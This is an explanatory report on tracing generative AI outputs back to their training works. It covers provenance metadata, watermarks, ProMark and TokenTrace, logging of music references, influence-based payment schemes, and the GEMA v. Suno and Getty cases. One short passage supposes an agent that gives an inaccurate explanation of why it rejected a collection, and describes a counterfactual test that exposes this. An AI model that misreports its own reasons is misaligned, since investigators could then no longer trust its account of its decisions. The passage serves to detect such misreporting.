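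Chang and Zhu's audit of a pipeline for synthetic Japanese speech shows how tracing can work well and how it can fail. Models produced notes and spoken dialogue from scenarios written by people. Another model checked the text, and a speech program turned it into sound. The later records were good. Each version of the training set had a permanent identifier, and the auditors could match two training runs to the exact 182 clips they used and to their outputs on 39 other clips.

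The earlier records had gaps. The pipeline stored the generating model's general name instead of a dated version, and that name can refer to different versions over time. The clips had no record of the speech program and code version that produced them, and the prompt for one automatic check had no version number. So the auditors could trace a clip forwards to a model's output but not backwards to everything that had produced it. The audit covered one small pipeline, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

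Chang and Zhu recommend recording the source, generator version, prompt, settings, code and filter results for every synthetic item, and linking the item to each training run that used it. They also recommend stating the type of each link, so that "generated from" can't be confused with "similar to". An agent could record all of this automatically, but only if its developer has set up the pipeline to store it.

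Even a complete log of an agent's actions may not explain them. An agent might write that it rejected a collection because the pictures were blurred, when the file names had more effect on its choice. An investigator can test the explanation by giving the agent sharp versions of the same pictures under the same names. If it still rejects them, blur was not needed for the decision. The test requires the same version of the agent, and a general model name in the log may not be enough to identify it.

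## Recording origins in advance

A developer can record origins while building the model or generating the work, rather than reconstruct them afterward with the methods described so far. The available records help answer different questions, although people often treat them as interchangeable.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Output mark: a watermark or signed metadata in the finished file | A model generated the work, and often which model | Which works the model learned from |
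| Training mark: a watermark in the training works that reappears in outputs | The model links the output to a marked group of works | Any influence from unmarked works |
| Input log: a list of the works supplied for one generation | Which works the model received as references | Which works taught the model to make pictures or music at all |

A developer can also design the model itself for later tracing, as Dai and Gifford did with their diffusion ensembles.

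### Marking the finished file

Signed metadata is a record attached to a file. The main open standard for it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The generating program records which tool made the file, computes a short code (a hash) from the file's contents, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes even one pixel, the hash no longer matches. An editing program that supports the standard adds a signed entry to the file's record for each edit.

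A file's recorded history begins when the program creates the file, so it normally contains nothing about the model's training. The law firm Venable (2026) writes that C2PA does not solve attribution by itself, but favours recording information as early as possible over reconstructing it after release.

Metadata is easy to lose. A screenshot of a picture does not keep the record of its origin, and a copy saved in another format may not either. A missing record is therefore not evidence that a person made the work.

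An invisible watermark survives a screenshot better than metadata does because it is part of the picture or sound. The generator makes small changes that people don't notice but a matching detector can recognise. For example, Kociszewski and colleagues add a fixed pattern to the starting noise. A watermark identifies the exact model only if the developer gives each version its own mark.

Compression, cropping and blurring weaken watermarks, and detectors sometimes flag works that no model generated. People can also remove marks deliberately, so an unmarked file may still come from a generator that marks all its output.

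### Who has to mark outputs

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers to mark generated images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable format. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, but delayed the marking duty only for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, which had until 2 December to comply. Newer systems had to comply immediately.

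Both dates have now passed. Providers that don't comply risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The mark only has to show that a model generated the work, so it doesn't have to list any works the model was trained on.

A voluntary code gives providers practical steps for meeting the duty. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June. The code calls for signatories to combine several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, the European Commission reports. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190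 signatories* lists Black Forest Labs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Synthesia among the providers that signed.

A company that signs the EU AI Act Code of Practice is making a promise, but its signature doesn't show which products already mark their outputs. Google has its own watermark, SynthID, and supports C2PA. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, also names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in Google's work on transparency. An investigator still has to check each file for metadata and run it through the detectors for the generators likely to have made it.

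Since September 2025, China has required synthetic content to carry a label in the file's metadata and, in many cases, one that people can see or hear. California passed a marking law in 2024 and later postponed its start from January to August 2026.

Since August 2025, the AI Act has also required providers of new general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. Providers can name a large collection without listing the works in it, so a photographer who learns that a developer used an image collection would still have to search it for their own work.

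### Putting marks into the training works

A training mark is meant to pass from the training works through the model into its outputs. *ProMark* (Asnani, Collomosse and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach to attribution. It divides the training images into groups, called concepts, such as all paintings by one artist or all pictures of one kind of object. Each group gets its own string of 160 bits (0s and 1s).

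An existing watermarking program hides the string in 100 random images. Averaging the differences between the marked and unmarked versions cancels most of the images' content and leaves a faint pattern that represents the string. The developer adds this pattern to every image in the group:

marked image = original image + m × pattern

The strength m is a compromise. At full strength, the pattern leaves visible traces, so the researchers mostly used 0.3.

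Training on marked images is not enough. In one test, a model trained with only the ordinary loss produced readable marks so rarely that attribution was right 2% of the time, compared with 100% for the full method. ProMark therefore adds a second loss. During training, a decoder reads the bits from the model's estimate of the clean image, and the program penalises wrong bits:

total loss = diffusion loss + 2 × watermark loss

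This result matters to artists who hope to mark their own works before a developer collects them. It fits Meintz and colleagues' finding that existing marks vanished in latent diffusion models. ProMark works with such a model because the developer trains it to preserve the marks, so the method depends on the developer's cooperation.

To trace a new picture, the decoder reads its bits and the program chooses the group whose string matches them in the most positions. For example, if the decoder reads 10110, the bits match 10010 in four positions and 01101 in one, so the program chooses the group with the string 10010.

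The table compares ProMark at a strength of 0.3 with the best of five methods that search for similar images.

| Collection | Groups | ProMark | Best similarity method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Stock, near-duplicate templates and icons | 100 | 100% | 99.9% |
| LSUN, types of scene | 10 | 95.1% | 87.4% |
| WikiArt, artists | 23 | 97.5% | 77.6% |
| WikiArt, styles | 28 | 98.1% | 60.8% |
| ImageNet, objects | 1,000 | 83.1% | 62.8% |

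These figures come from a test in which the researchers marked images the model had not seen, added a random amount of noise and had the model remove it. When the noise was light, some of the original mark may have survived, which makes the test easier. A better test used 10,000 entirely new pictures from a version of the ImageNet model that takes a class label as its prompt. ProMark identified the requested class for 87.3% of them, compared with 50.2% for the best similarity method.

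ProMark can also handle many groups. On stock images, its accuracy fell from 100% with 10 groups to 82% with 65,536 groups of only 24 images each.

Asnani and colleagues could also put two marks in one image, one in each half. They tested this on contemporary artworks, with one mark for the medium and one for the subject, and identified both correctly in 84.7% of cases. The marks reduced image quality somewhat. On a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, the score for ImageNet rose from 13.28 to 17.63, where lower is better.

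### What a recovered training mark means

Asnani and colleagues describe the marks as evidence that the training data caused the output, but their tests support a narrower claim. They counted a reading as correct when it matched the image's known group or the requested class, and they did not retrain the model without a group to see whether the picture changed.

The mark shows which group the model associates with the picture, but it doesn't measure how much that group influenced the picture. If another illustrator in the training set draws in nearly the same style, the model might have made almost the same picture without the marked group in its training data.

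Unmarked works are a more practical problem, because the program always chooses the closest string, even for a picture that has no connection to any marked group. If the decoder read 160 random bits from such a picture, the bits would match any given string in about 80 positions. The best of 65,536 strings would match in about 107 by chance. A tracing service would therefore have to set a minimum number of matching bits and report no source below it.

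A developer can fine-tune an existing generator on marked images, but everything the generator learned earlier remains unmarked. ProMark also requires the developer to choose the groups before training, and Asnani and colleagues leave adding new ones to later research.

Later methods do not mark the training images. CustomMark (2025) changes the prompt instead, and *TokenTrace* (Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) changes both the prompt and the starting noise. When a prompt contains a registered concept, such as an artist's style, a small network slightly alters the numbers that represent that word, and a second network adds a pattern to the noise. Both changes carry the concept's 16-bit code. To read the code, the investigator gives a third network the picture and a question about one concept, so the investigator can check an object and a style separately even where they overlap.

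| Method | WikiArt styles | ImageNet objects | Two custom concepts in one picture | Four general concepts in one picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProMark | 87.2% | 87.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| CustomMark | 89.3% | 87.1% | 85.1% | 72.8% |
| TokenTrace | 91.7% | 90.4% | 88.6% | 81.6% |

Zhang and colleagues report using 100 generated images for the WikiArt test, so gaps of two or three points could be due to chance. TokenTrace's lead with four concepts is larger. TokenTrace can also learn new concepts after its initial training. When the researchers expanded a set of 10 styles to 20, two at a time, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 94.1%, and each addition needed only 10% of the original number of training steps.

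Ordinary editing weakened TokenTrace's marks without destroying them. Accuracy on WikiArt styles fell from 91.7% to 88.2% after JPEG compression, 86.6% after cropping and resizing, 84.8% after blurring and 82.9% after adding noise.

TokenTrace's marks mean something different from ProMark's. The researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had already finished training on unmarked images, so a mark shows that the prompt named a registered concept, not that the model drew on particular training works. If a user gets the same style by describing it in other words, the program has no registered word to alter, and the picture carries no mark for that style.

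### Choosing the references before generating

A service that logs its inputs does not need to recover a source from the output. *Attribution-by-Design* (Morreale, Hutiri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a music service that generates from songs the user has chosen. Its model learns from a training set, and users choose reference songs from a catalogue called the inference set. A song can be in both sets, one or neither.

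The proposed service works in four steps:

1. The user selects one or more reference songs. The choice can cover a whole song, one aspect such as the guitar sound, or a short passage. A user who doesn't know what to choose can describe the music in words, and the program suggests songs from the catalogue for the user to accept or reject.
2. The program checks the permissions for each song. An artist might allow the use of a whole song but not of its separate elements, or private use but not commercial release. The default is no permission, and artists can withdraw consent later.
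3. An encoder converts the chosen songs into tokens, and the model generates new music from them.
4. The program logs the songs and the results of the checks, and credit goes to the owners of the chosen songs.

The log reliably records which songs the user chose, but not which songs the model learned from to produce a melody or the sound of a drum kit. Morreale and colleagues regard attribution to training works as technically intractable for now and leave it out of their design. They also acknowledge that the encoder, decoder and text-matching network were trained on human work that the log doesn't cover.

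The gap grows when the user specifies little. If someone chooses one song for its guitar and says nothing about melody, the model may produce a melody from what it learned in training. Morreale and colleagues suggest that the program could instead pick reference songs for the missing elements, so that the log would include those songs too.

Their design was only a proposal, and in May 2026 Han and colleagues wrote that existing music generators did not support it. Sony AI's *Protecting Creators' Rights in the Age of AI* points out that no attribution record exists for a song that an unlicensed model makes from a text prompt.

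### Checking that the logged inputs mattered

A reference song given to a model can have no effect on the output. Kim and colleagues tested for this with MixAudio, which takes no text input. For each stem, the user supplies a one- or two-second recording as a prompt. When adding a stem to an existing track, the user also supplies a mix of the existing stems as context. The prompt should determine the new stem's timbre and playing style, and the context should determine its harmony.

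High similarity between a stem and its prompt does not prove that the prompt influenced the stem. On tracks that MixAudio had not seen, its stems had a style similarity of 0.516 to their own prompts, compared with 0.534 for ACE-Step 1.5, an open music model. But ACE-Step's stems also had a similarity of 0.123 to prompts from other tracks, while MixAudio's had 0.000. ACE-Step's outputs resembled each other more, so its higher score partly reflected a similarity to prompts in general.

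Kim and colleagues then replaced one input, kept the other and generated the stem again. The table gives averages for MixAudio. Unrelated clips score about 0.66 for timbre and 0.02 for harmony, while a stem and its own input score about 0.92 and 0.20.

| Input replaced | Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Timbre, with the new prompt | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Prompt | Timbre, with the old prompt | 0.92 | 0.64 |
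| Prompt | Harmony, with the unchanged context | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Context | Harmony, with the new context | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Context | Harmony, with the old context | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Context | Timbre, with the unchanged prompt | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Each input changed the property it was meant to control and barely affected the other. ACE-Step also followed the prompt's timbre, but its harmony scores stayed at or below 0.10 with every context recording. A log of its inputs would therefore list context recordings that had little effect on the harmony.

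These are averages over many stems, so they don't prove that every logged recording shaped its output. For a disputed track, an investigator with access to the generator can repeat the swap on that track alone. The swap can't reveal a copied training work that nobody supplied as an input, such as the one unlogged recording that Kim and colleagues found in their audit. Finding such a copy still requires searching the training set.

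## Using a trace to pay creators or settle a dispute

To turn attribution scores into payments, someone has to decide what the money is for, how to treat negative scores and who gets the fee when no work stands out. In a dispute, the parties first have to establish which legal question they could use a score to answer.

### Paying for influence that every output shares

Global influence causes an obvious problem for payment. If a few tracks score high for almost every output, they collect part of almost every fee. Suppose two tracks have these scores for three outputs:

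| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of track A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Score of track B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| A's share of the fee by raw score | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| A's score minus its average of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B's score minus its average of 2 | 4 | −2 | −2 |

With a fee of €1 per output, dividing the money by raw score gives A €2.40 and B €0.60. After each track's average is subtracted, the only positive score is B's for the first output, so B gets that fee and neither track has a claim to the other €2. If they split that €2 equally, A ends up with €1 and B with €2, so changing the rule changes which track earns more, even though the scores are the same.

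In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, published in November 2026, the researchers who developed *ARIA* and a new co-author split each score into a global, a group and a specific part. They first put the scores for each output on a common scale:

z = (score − average score for that output) / standard deviation of the scores for that output

They then calculate three parts for each training segment, which add up to z:

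global part = average of the segment's z over all outputs

group part = average of (z − global part) over the outputs in one group

specific part = z − global part − group part

The k-means algorithm groups outputs whose scores follow similar patterns across the training segments. Suppose a segment has z values of 3 and 2 for the outputs in one group and 1 and −2 for those in another. Its global part is 1, its group parts are 1.5 and −1.5, and its specific parts are 0.5, −0.5, 1.5 and −1.5.

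Even the common scale can change who gets paid. In the example with tracks A and B, it would turn the two scores for each output into +1 and −1. A would then have a positive specific score for outputs 2 and 3, so its creator could claim both fees.

### How large the shared part is

The researchers fine-tuned two sizes each of MusicGen and InspireMusic, both of which predict tokens, on 30,000 ten-second segments from 10,000 tracks. They then generated 480 outputs with each model, using eight prompts in each of 12 genres and five seeds per prompt. They measured the global part as a share of the total squared scores, which the table gives for five of the methods.

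| Method | MusicGen small | MusicGen large | InspireMusic Base | InspireMusic 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 13.5% | 13.9% | 45.4% | 65.1% |
| Plain gradient products | 10.6% | 13.1% | 36.0% | 40.3% |
| LoGra | 5.9% | 7.0% | 13.2% | 13.4% |
| FactGrass | 5.4% | 5.8% | 11.4% | 11.5% |
| TRAK | 3.2% | 2.3% | 4.2% | 3.6% |

The lowest share was 1.4%, for a version of TRAK with a different setting. Chance alone would give about 0.2%. The group part accounted for another 3% to 24%. These are shares of squared scores, so a global share of 40% doesn't mean that 40% of the money would go to the same tracks. TRAK did best in this check but did badly on part of another generator in *ARIA*, so a payment service would have to repeat the check on its own model.

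Earlier research attributed global influence to training works with unusually large gradients. In these models, a segment's global score depended little on the size of its gradient and more on whether the gradient pointed in a direction the outputs' gradients shared. Ignoring gradient size, by using cosines instead of dot products, therefore changed the global share by less than half a percentage point in every model.

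### Testing each part by removal

To check that the three parts reflect real effects, the researchers fine-tuned the original model again without the 3,000 segments that ranked highest on one part, then measured the probability the resulting model assigned to the earlier outputs. They compared the result with that of removing 3,000 random segments. For both plain gradient products and TRAK, they made one list of top-ranked segments for the global part, one for each of 12 groups and one for each of 12 prompts.

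Removing the global list made the outputs as a whole less probable. Removing a group's list affected that group more than the others, and removing a prompt's specific list affected that prompt more than others in the same group. On average, these results held for both methods on all four models. For the small MusicGen with TRAK, removing a prompt's specific list lowered the average log-probability per token by 0.0072 more for that prompt than for others in its group, an extra fall of about 0.7% in the typical token's probability.

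The tests support the split, but each list contained a tenth of the training data, so the tests can't justify a payment for any one track. They also cover only the fine-tuning data. Both models had already learned from other music, whose creators would get nothing under these scores.

It is also unclear what a payment for the group part would reward, because the groups matched neither genre nor simple features of the sound. The choice of groups affects the specific part too. When the researchers grouped outputs by genre instead, about half of the 50 segments with the highest specific scores were replaced for the simplest gradient methods, and 20% to 36% for the other methods. A track could therefore gain or lose a royalty because of a grouping rule unrelated to it.

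### A flat fee for training

The researchers consider the global part closer in scope to a general payment for training than to a royalty on one output. The removal test supports this, since the works with high global scores helped the model's outputs in general. A training fee would also pay creators when an output has no clear source.

Dividing that fee by global score is harder to defend. The scores differ greatly between methods, and they are averages over the chosen outputs, so the tracks could rank differently for a service whose users mostly request folk songs than for one whose users prefer techno. An equal fee for every track requires only a list of the training data, but an hour-long symphony and a ten-second jingle would earn the same unless the parties agree on another measure, such as duration.

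Influence may also be too narrow a basis for credit. In *Engaging the many‑hands problem of generative‑AI outputs*, Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024) treat the difference a contribution makes as one of several considerations, along with the contributor's control over the result and the contribution's originality. If a hundred others have copied a painter's style, each of the painter's own works might have almost no influence even though the style was the painter's idea, because the copies could replace it in the training set.

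### What different payment rules reward

| Basis for payment | What the payer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | A score for every work and output | Methods disagree, and replaceable works earn little |
| Resemblance | A search for similar works | Works the model never used can earn money |
| Use in training | A list of training works | Works earn the same however much they contributed |
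| Share of revenue | The provider's income and a rule for dividing it | The share sets the total but not who receives it |

Payment by resemblance is the easiest to explain to a musician, who can listen to the match, but it would reward different tracks from payment by influence. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* cites earlier work on music in which resemblance and influence agreed on the most influential tracks but only poorly on the rest. In that work, some similar tracks had a negative influence.

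Some legal scholars favour legislation that requires a general payment for training on copyrighted works, and one proposes a lump sum based on the provider's revenue. In EU policy discussions, authors' societies have asked for payment when a work was used and influenced an output, but participants have not agreed on how to establish that influence.

The parties to recent disputes and deals have relied more on the fact that works were used than on how much each work influenced the output. In *Court rules in favour of music creators*, GEMA, a German collecting society that licenses music for its members, says Suno should pay licence fees for systematically using GEMA's repertoire and exploiting it commercially. That demand doesn't depend on measuring each song's influence.

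Anthropic's settlement with book authors, which a US court approved in July 2026, pays about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books, according to *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), an analysis by the law firm SKW Schwarz. The payment is the same for every book, however much a model learned from it. But the settlement concerned pirated copies, so the payment is not a price for a training licence.

Getty Images, a large picture library, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in June 2026. Gould (2026), in *Why is the world’s largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, describes it as a display agreement. A display licence can set a payment for each use of a picture, so no one has to estimate what a model learned from it.

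### Which trace answers which legal question

| Legal question | Useful evidence | What it doesn't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer use the work? | The training list, an admission, or a membership test on a whole collection | Whether any output copies the work |
| Did the model copy the work? | Near-copies from simple prompts, with controls for coincidence | Whether the copying was lawful |
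| Is the output too similar? | A comparison of the protected elements of both works | Whether the similarity came from the training work |

An influence score is relevant mainly to whether the model copied the work, but a positive score is far from proof. Thousands of works can have positive scores for an output that copies none of them. Legal claims also depend on facts that no attribution method can establish, such as where the training took place and whether the developer obtained the works lawfully.

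Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* describes a lawsuit in which the photography company Evox alleges that three companies used at least 100,000 of its car photographs to train image generators. The companies' training records could settle whether they did, without anyone having to trace a generated picture.

### Evidence from outputs in the Suno case

GEMA's case against Suno concerned five songs and the chorus of a sixth. Suno had trained its model on millions of recordings that included them, and the court had to decide whether the model had memorised them.

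GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style, with no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. The Munich Regional Court I (2026) lists how many times they entered the same prompt for each song:

| Song | Identical prompts |
|---|---|
| Atemlos durch die Nacht | 176 |
| Big in Japan | 124 |
| Daddy Cool | 14 |
| Forever Young | 12 |
| Rasputin | 8 |
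| Mambo No. 5 (chorus) | 4 |

PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the court inferred from the match between the songs and the outputs that the model had memorised the songs. The court held that a song fixed in the probabilities a model calculates is a reproduction, much like a song in a compressed MP3 file.

GEMA said that other attempts had also produced infringing outputs and that it had submitted the clearest example for each song. Choosing the best of many attempts makes an accidental match more likely. Suno makes two recordings per prompt, so 176 prompts produce 352. If each recording had a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching the melody by accident, the chance of at least one match would be about 30%, compared with 0.8% for the eight recordings from four prompts.

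A long match in melody, harmony and rhythm is far less likely than that to be an accident. A control would still have strengthened the evidence. An investigator could enter, the same number of times, the lyrics of comparable songs that Suno had not trained on and check whether their real melodies appeared in the output.

The judges listened to the music and compared it themselves. They considered expert opinions from both sides but refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert. They decided, for example, that replacing a major sixth with a minor sixth did not stop a listener from recognising the original. The legal test was therefore a musical comparison, and a similarity score from an embedding network cannot replace it.

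The number of prompts also led the court to reject GEMA's claim that the works had been made available to the public. Under German law, making a work available means that people can access it when they choose, and some outputs had taken up to 176 prompts. The court did accept a broader claim of communication to the public.

The outputs also affected the Munich court's ruling on training done in the United States. The court applied US law and rejected fair use, the US exception that allows some unlicensed copying. It treated two US rulings in favour of Anthropic and Meta as different because those cases involved no outputs that closely resembled the training works. A near-copy can therefore help a claimant challenge the training as well as the output. Suno can still appeal.

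The same court had accepted similar evidence in November 2025, in GEMA's lawsuit against OpenAI over song lyrics. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that both sides agreed the lyrics had been used in training and that the court ruled out coincidence because the matching texts were long and complex. OpenAI has appealed.

### Getty and the limits of a claim about every image

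Getty sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, but during the trial it withdrew its claim about training. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty admitted it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Proof that the model had learned from Getty's pictures would not have shown where the training happened.

Getty also argued that the model itself was an infringing copy. The judge rejected this in November 2025, finding that the model's parameters do not store the pictures, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* contrasts this with the Munich court's finding that a model can store works, and argues that the important question is whether it can reproduce them.

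Carlini and colleagues extracted near-copies of only a few of the Stable Diffusion training images they tried. Because the model can reproduce some training images but hasn't been shown to reproduce them all, a claimant needs evidence about the particular work in dispute.

Getty had limited success with its trade mark claims, because some generated pictures contained versions of its watermark. Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI* reports that the judge held Stability AI responsible for this, rather than the person who wrote the prompt. A repeated logo is good evidence that the model was trained on pictures with that logo, but it doesn't show which ones.

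A High Court judge later allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that Getty was about to put its case to the Court of Appeal.

In the US case Andersen v. Stability AI, the claimants argued that every output was an unlawful derivative because the model had copied their works in training. According to Techdirt's *The AI Copyright Hype* (2024), the court found it implausible that every output relied on copyrighted training images. This ruling, too, makes evidence about particular works and outputs more useful than a general account of how the model was built.

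### If no single work made a difference

Dai and Gifford found that removing one work from the training data often leaves an output nearly unchanged. Dai told Yavuz that a company could remove a disputed image and use the unchanged output as evidence against infringement. This could help the company's defense because copyright doesn't forbid coincidental similarity, so claimants commonly have to show that the maker had access to their work as well as that the two works are similar.

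This would weaken the claim that exposure to the image caused the similarity. It would not disprove access, since a training list containing the image shows that the model was exposed to it. A convincing test would also have to remove any reproductions of the image.

Gifford told MIT that unattributable outputs raise questions about fair use, copyright in the outputs and payment to authors. But Gifford also said companies would have to revise their models to show that they weren't producing derivatives of individual works.

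James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that reliable attribution could distinguish copying from coincidence. He thinks the study gives reason to expect attribution to fail for the models that matter, so courts would need other ways to assess copying. The Munich court did this in the OpenAI case by considering how long and complex the matching texts were.

Yavuz replies that a company can be liable for how it trained a model even if one output can't be attributed. Dai finds it ironic that, if training on people's works is infringement, infringing on a larger scale makes each output less infringing. The Munich court's order against Suno covers copying songs for training separately from reproducing them in outputs, so a company that successfully defended one output would still face the training claim.

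The US Copyright Office went further in May 2025, suggesting that training might infringe copyright even without similar outputs if the outputs dilute the market for works of the same kind, according to *The New Art Forgers* (Geddes, 2026). An illustrator could lose commissions to thousands of generated pictures that don't resemble their work. Evidence of market dilution would come from sales and prices, and a removal test on one picture would have little bearing on it.
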